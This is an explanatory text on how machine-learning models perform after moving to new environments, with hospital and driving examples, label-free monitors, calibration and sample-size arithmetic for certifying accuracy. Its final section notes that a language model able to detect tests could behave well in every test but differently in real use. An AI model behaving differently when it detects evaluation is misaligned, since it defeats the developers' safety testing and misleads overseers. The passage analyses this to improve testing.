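Other models transfer well. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* that a model for predicting delirium stayed accurate in live use at a second hospital without retraining, although it raised many false alarms.

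### Whether home scores predict scores elsewhere

Even if every model does worse in a new environment, a buyer might hope that the best model at home will also be the best there. This hope has some support. Miller and colleagues described a pattern in 2021 called accuracy on the line. Plot many models as points, with accuracy in the source on one axis and accuracy in the target on the other, and the points often lie close to a straight line:

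$$A_T \approx a + b\,A_S$$

If models that score 70% and 90% in the original environment score 50% and 70% in the target, a model that scores 80% in the original should score about 60% in the target. The engineer needs labelled target data to fit the line's coefficients, $a$ and $b$, but a later variant estimates the line from how often pairs of models agree, which requires no target labels.

In *Data Curation Matters*, Mattioli, Ait-Hadichou and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have found such lines for many shifts between image datasets, but they also show how a line can appear where there is no useful relation. They trained models to predict from census data whether people in several US states and Puerto Rico earn more than $50,000. In one version, a language model first turned each person's data into an embedding, and many of the models trained on these embeddings gave everyone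 the same answer.

If a model gives everyone the same answer, its accuracy is the share of people for whom that answer is right, so all models that give the same constant answer fall on one point of the plot. Suppose 50 such models score 60% at home and 50% in the target. Another 50 models work properly and score about 80% at home and 70% in the target, with standard deviations of 1 and 2 points. A straight line through all 100 explains about 98% of the variation in target accuracy, but it doesn't help in choosing among the 50 working models if their home and target scores are unrelated.

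A genuine line may not help with that choice either, because the candidates often have similar home scores. *A Reproducible and Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Dermoscopic Image Analysis* compared networks for classifying skin lesions. Their balanced accuracy, which weights all classes equally, ranged from 66.4% to 70.0% on images from the home collection and from 40.1% to 47.6% on 15,172 images from another. The network that scored best on the home images came second on the new ones, and the fourth best came first. The study calls this a reversal, which is a little strong. The home scores of these two networks differed by only one point, and a line that separates models at 50% from models at 90% cannot show which of them will do better elsewhere.

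The way engineers train a model can also make it depart from the usual relationship between accuracy in the training environment and accuracy in unseen ones. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, tuning all the weights instead of only the output layer raised accuracy in the training environment but lowered it in unseen ones.

The best model in one new environment may not be the best in the next. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 40 image classifiers on generated pictures with 14 kinds of change, such as snow, at five levels of severity. The classifiers' ranking depended on both the kind of change and its severity. A single test under light snow would therefore be a poor basis for choosing a classifier for heavy snow.

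#### Comparing the environments instead of the models

Westny, Axelsson and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, tried to predict from the data how well models transfer between datasets. They trained one network on 24 datasets of moving cars and pedestrians and used it to turn each traffic scene into a list of 32 numbers. They summarised each dataset by the mean and covariance of these numbers, treating them as normally distributed. They then compared datasets by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly the training distribution covers the target distribution.

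Like the transfer exponent, the divergence depends on direction. Take a single feature with the same mean in both environments but a standard deviation of 1 in the target and 10 in the source. The divergence is

$$\ln\frac{10}{1} + \frac{1^2}{2\cdot 10^2} - \frac{1}{2} \approx 1.8$$

The divergence is about 47 when source and target are swapped. The direction matters because a source covers a target narrower than itself but leaves most of a broader one uncovered. The driving data showed the same asymmetry, with a divergence of 358 when the large Waymo dataset was the source and the smaller nuScenes dataset the target, and 36,602 when they were swapped.

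Westny and colleagues then trained a separate prediction network on each dataset and tested it on the other 23, which gave 552 pairs. Each network predicted six possible paths for each road user over the next three seconds, and its error was the average distance between the true path and the closest prediction. The rank correlation between divergence and error was 0.811, which is strong evidence that the data contain information about how well a network trained on one dataset will work on another.

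But the error in metres depends on both the avoidable gap and how hard the target is to predict. A car on a motorway travels much further in three seconds than a pedestrian, so predictions for it can miss by more. On its own, the ratio of the two datasets' average speeds had a rank correlation of 0.624 with the error. Subtracting the error of a network trained on the target itself would show how well the divergence predicts the avoidable gap. A rank correlation also indicates only which source is likely to do better, not how large the error will be. In a test with one target dataset, sources with a lower divergence generally gave better results after fine-tuning too. The method is useful for choosing a source to train on, but not for establishing that a system is accurate enough.

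### Whether a model signals its own failure

A classifier usually attaches a probability to its answer. If these probabilities are calibrated, answers given with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, and average confidence equals accuracy. A user could then detect a loss of accuracy from a fall in average confidence, without any labels.

A model that is well calibrated where it was developed may be poorly calibrated elsewhere. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. On patients from another area, its AUC was still close to 0.90, but only 61 cases occurred for every 100 it predicted. Its calibration slope was 0.304, so a difference in predicted log-odds corresponded to a true difference only about 30% as large. Even if its predictions had been right on average,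 two patients with predicted risks of 5% and 95% would have had true risks of about 29% and 71%.

Engineers can often correct a model's miscalibrated probabilities with little effort. *Progress in sepsis prediction models*, a review, recommends methods such as Platt scaling, which fits a new slope and intercept to a sepsis model's log-odds. Estimating even these two numbers requires local labels, so the model's confidence cannot replace a local test.

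In other failures, confidence stays high. Oppelt and colleagues' network was confident when it misjudged how demanding a driver's task was, and the networks trained without strong cyclones underestimated Hurricane Lee's strength in every run.

#### Alarms that need no labels

*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) introduces CALD, a more elaborate monitor that tests how easily a model can be made to contradict itself. CALD is for networks that make predictions from tables. These networks train on millions of artificial tables. To use one on a new table, an engineer gives it labelled rows along with the rows to predict, and leaves its weights unchanged.

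CALD tests whether a batch of 128 unlabelled rows from a new environment differs from the source data. It briefly fine-tunes the last part of the network to predict the labels of some source rows, called the anchor, while changing its original predictions on the batch. If the batch resembles the source, changing those predictions interferes with fitting the anchor, so the anchor loss stays high, but if the batch is very different, the network can do both and the anchor loss falls. CALD repeats the procedure with 50 batches known to come from the source and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor loss is among the lowest 5%.

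Nguyen and colleagues tested it on 14 datasets, with two networks called TabICL and TabPFN. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points, which gave seven harmful shifts and seven harmless ones. Averaging their results over each group of seven gives these figures:

| Monitor | Harmful shifts: batches with an alarm | Harmless shifts: batches without one |
|---|---|---|
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 57% |
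| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 47% |
| The model's highest probability | 95% | 45% |
| Distance between the inputs (MMD) | 94% | 17% |

Detecting that the inputs have changed isn't enough. The monitor in the last row does this, and it raises an alarm at almost any change, harmful or not. CALD with TabICL does best overall, but a simple check on the model's own confidence catches as many harmful shifts and raises only somewhat more false alarms. With TabPFN, CALD missed 81% of the batches of tumour images from a new hospital, where accuracy fell by 8.9 points.

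The count of false alarms slightly overstates the errors of all the monitors. In two of the shifts counted as harmless, accuracy fell by 4.4 and 4.5 points, and a hospital might well want an alarm for that. But in a dataset on the readmission of diabetic patients, accuracy rose by 2.3 points, and CALD still raised an alarm for at least 92% of batches.

Nguyen and colleagues explain why no monitor that works without labels can be perfect. If the correct answers stay the same, a change in the inputs affects accuracy only by changing how often the model receives inputs that it gets wrong. For example, a hospital might receive twice as many elderly patients, but accuracy won't fall if the model is right about them. Such a monitor can detect the change but can't identify which inputs the model gets wrong.

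Such a monitor also cannot detect pure concept shift, which leaves the inputs unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues exclude both concept shift and label shift from what CALD is meant to detect. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe, though an alarm is a good reason to label some local samples.

#### Looking inside a language model

*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) looks for signs of failure in a language model's internal computation. In one task, the model has to determine whether an item's price lies between two bounds. Earlier research had found where the model stores the results of intermediate steps in such tasks. To check a new question, the test copies the result stored for it into the model's processing of other questions that the model is known to answer correctly.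 If the output changes to match the answer to the new question, the model is probably using its usual method, and its answer is more likely to be right.

Checking whether a model is using its usual method to solve a task predicted correct answers better than the model's confidence did under shifts such as replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign. Averaged across tests, this check improved the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones by 13.84% over earlier methods. However, researchers must first work out how the model solves the task, which they have done for few tasks that matter in practice. The check also would not detect concept shift, where the correct answer changes, because the model can still carry out its usual method perfectly.

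### Whether a few samples can both repair and certify

A user needs labelled samples from the new environment to establish a model's accuracy there, because neither its scores in the training environment nor automatic alarms can do so. Twenty samples are sometimes enough to correct much of the model's error, but they are far too few to confirm that the correction worked.

Suppose an engineer tests an adapted model on $n$ fresh random samples and finds no errors. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The highest error rate for which the chance is still 5% is

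$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

and any higher rate can be rejected with 95% confidence. This limit is close to $3/n$:

| Fresh samples, all answered correctly | Upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single error among the 20 raises the limit from 13.9% to 21.6%. A test that allows no errors also fails many good models. A model with a true error rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of making no errors on 300 samples, so a hospital that wants to establish a rate below 1% should plan for a larger sample and allow some errors.

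Most medical models make errors much more often than that. In the invented example of the network that reads scans, 20 labelled scans from the new site lowered the error from 25% to 16%. To show with 95% confidence that the error is below 20%, the hospital would need about 230 more labelled scans, over ten times as many as it used to lower the error, even if the network misread exactly 16% of them.

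The samples used to adapt a network cannot also be used to test it, because a large network can memorise them. Splitting them into 10 for adaptation and 10 for testing leaves less data for adaptation, and the error rate could still be as high as 26% even if all 10 test answers are correct. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The engineer adapts the network several times, leaving out a few different samples each time and testing on those. But this estimates how well the procedure works with slightly fewer samples, and the formula above does not apply because the adapted networks share most of their data.

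Choosing among several models also requires more test data than checking one. Suppose ten adapted models each have a true error rate of 14%, and an engineer tests each on its own 20 fresh samples. Each model has about a 5% chance of making no errors, but the chance that at least one of the ten makes none is about 39%. To keep 95% confidence whichever model the engineer picks, the upper limit on the true error rate after a perfect score on 20 samples has to rise from 14% to about 23%.

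The formula also assumes independent samples from the population that matters. Twenty images of four patients carry less information than one image each of twenty patients. Only ill patients count towards the sample when measuring how often a model misses disease. To show that it misses fewer than 1% of them, a hospital needs about 300 ill patients and no misses. If the disease affects 1% of patients, a random sample would need about 30,000 people to include that many cases. The hospital can instead select confirmed cases from its records, if they resemble the cases the model will be used on.

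### Local tests, staged release and updates

Most of the studies of medical models recommend testing a model locally before use. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* found that AUC fell by 0.2 to 0.3 when networks moved between countries. It recommends that hospitals test a model on their own patient groups and equipment, and recalibrate it on local data. The Nigerian results show why the groups matter, since the AUROC was 0.865 for all patients but only 0.581 for those with high blood glucose.

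A hospital can collect test data at little risk by first running the model without showing staff its output. Engineers later compare the model's answers with the diagnoses. If the results are good enough, the hospital can let the model advise staff in one department, then extend its use as evidence accumulates. The hospital should set an error limit for each stage in advance.

Test data become harder to interpret once staff act on the model's output. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a patient will become too cold during surgery, and the staff warm the patient. The patient's temperature then stays normal, so a useful prediction is recorded as a false alarm. Doctors who have seen the model's answer may also agree with it too often in their diagnoses, so some of the labels should come from people who have not seen it.

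A system that passes a test in a new environment can later become less reliable there, because the environment can change. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* tested a system that finds cases of self-harm in triage notes at a second hospital from 2012 to 2021. Overall, it found 73% of cases, and 71% of the notes it flagged were real cases. But the share of cases it found was mostly below the estimate from the original hospital until the middle of 2015, and fell again from late 2020. The share of flagged notes that were real cases dropped from early 2017 until early 2019, so a local test in 2016 would probably have given a reassuring result that no longer held in 2018.

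In the same study, a system trained only on the second hospital's notes needed six years of them to match the original system's performance at the first hospital. Collecting those notes would take an estimated 6,320 hours of work. Adapting the original system with local notes might take less work.

Monitoring needs only a small, steady supply of labels. Suppose a hospital labels 20 random cases a week for a model with an error rate of 5%. If the rate doubles, the expected number of errors in a week rises from one to two, too small an increase to distinguish from chance. Over a quarter, the hospital collects 260 labels and should expect 26 errors instead of 13, a difference of almost four standard errors. Alarms such as CALD can draw attention to a change sooner, and the hospital can then label more cases immediately.

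Monitoring is of little use unless someone can correct the model, but every correction produces an untested model. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including diagnostic software, lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with a device application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time.

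Such a plan suits few-shot adaptation, where the kind of change is known in advance but the local data are not. Its value depends on the tests it requires. A manufacturer that checks every update against the same 300 samples will gradually select updates that happen to do well on them. Using fresh samples for each update prevents this, but the chance that an inadequate update passes by luck still grows with the number of updates. If each of twelve monthly updates has a true error rate of 1%, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them makes no errors on 300 fresh samples.

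An update that helps one hospital can harm another. Westny and colleagues measured how much accuracy a network lost on its original driving data after fine-tuning on a second dataset. Across 20 pairs, the network generally lost more accuracy when the two datasets diverged more (rank correlation 0.729). A manufacturer that supplies one shared model to many hospitals therefore needs to test each update at every site, or at least at those least like the site that prompted the update.

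### Safety tests of language models

Developers of language models face the same problem when they test for harmful behaviour. If a model behaves acceptably in 300 randomly chosen test conversations, its rate of unacceptable behaviour in conversations of that kind is probably below 1%. This limit does not extend to actual use, where people's requests are more varied than any test. Test results are even weaker evidence if the model can detect a test, because two models could then behave identically in every test but differently in every real conversation. Running more tests that the models can detect would not reveal the difference. Developers have reported signs that some of their models can detect tests. Such signs make good test results less informative, though they are not evidence that a model behaves worse in use. Developers can reduce the problem by building tests from real conversations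 and checking random samples of actual use.
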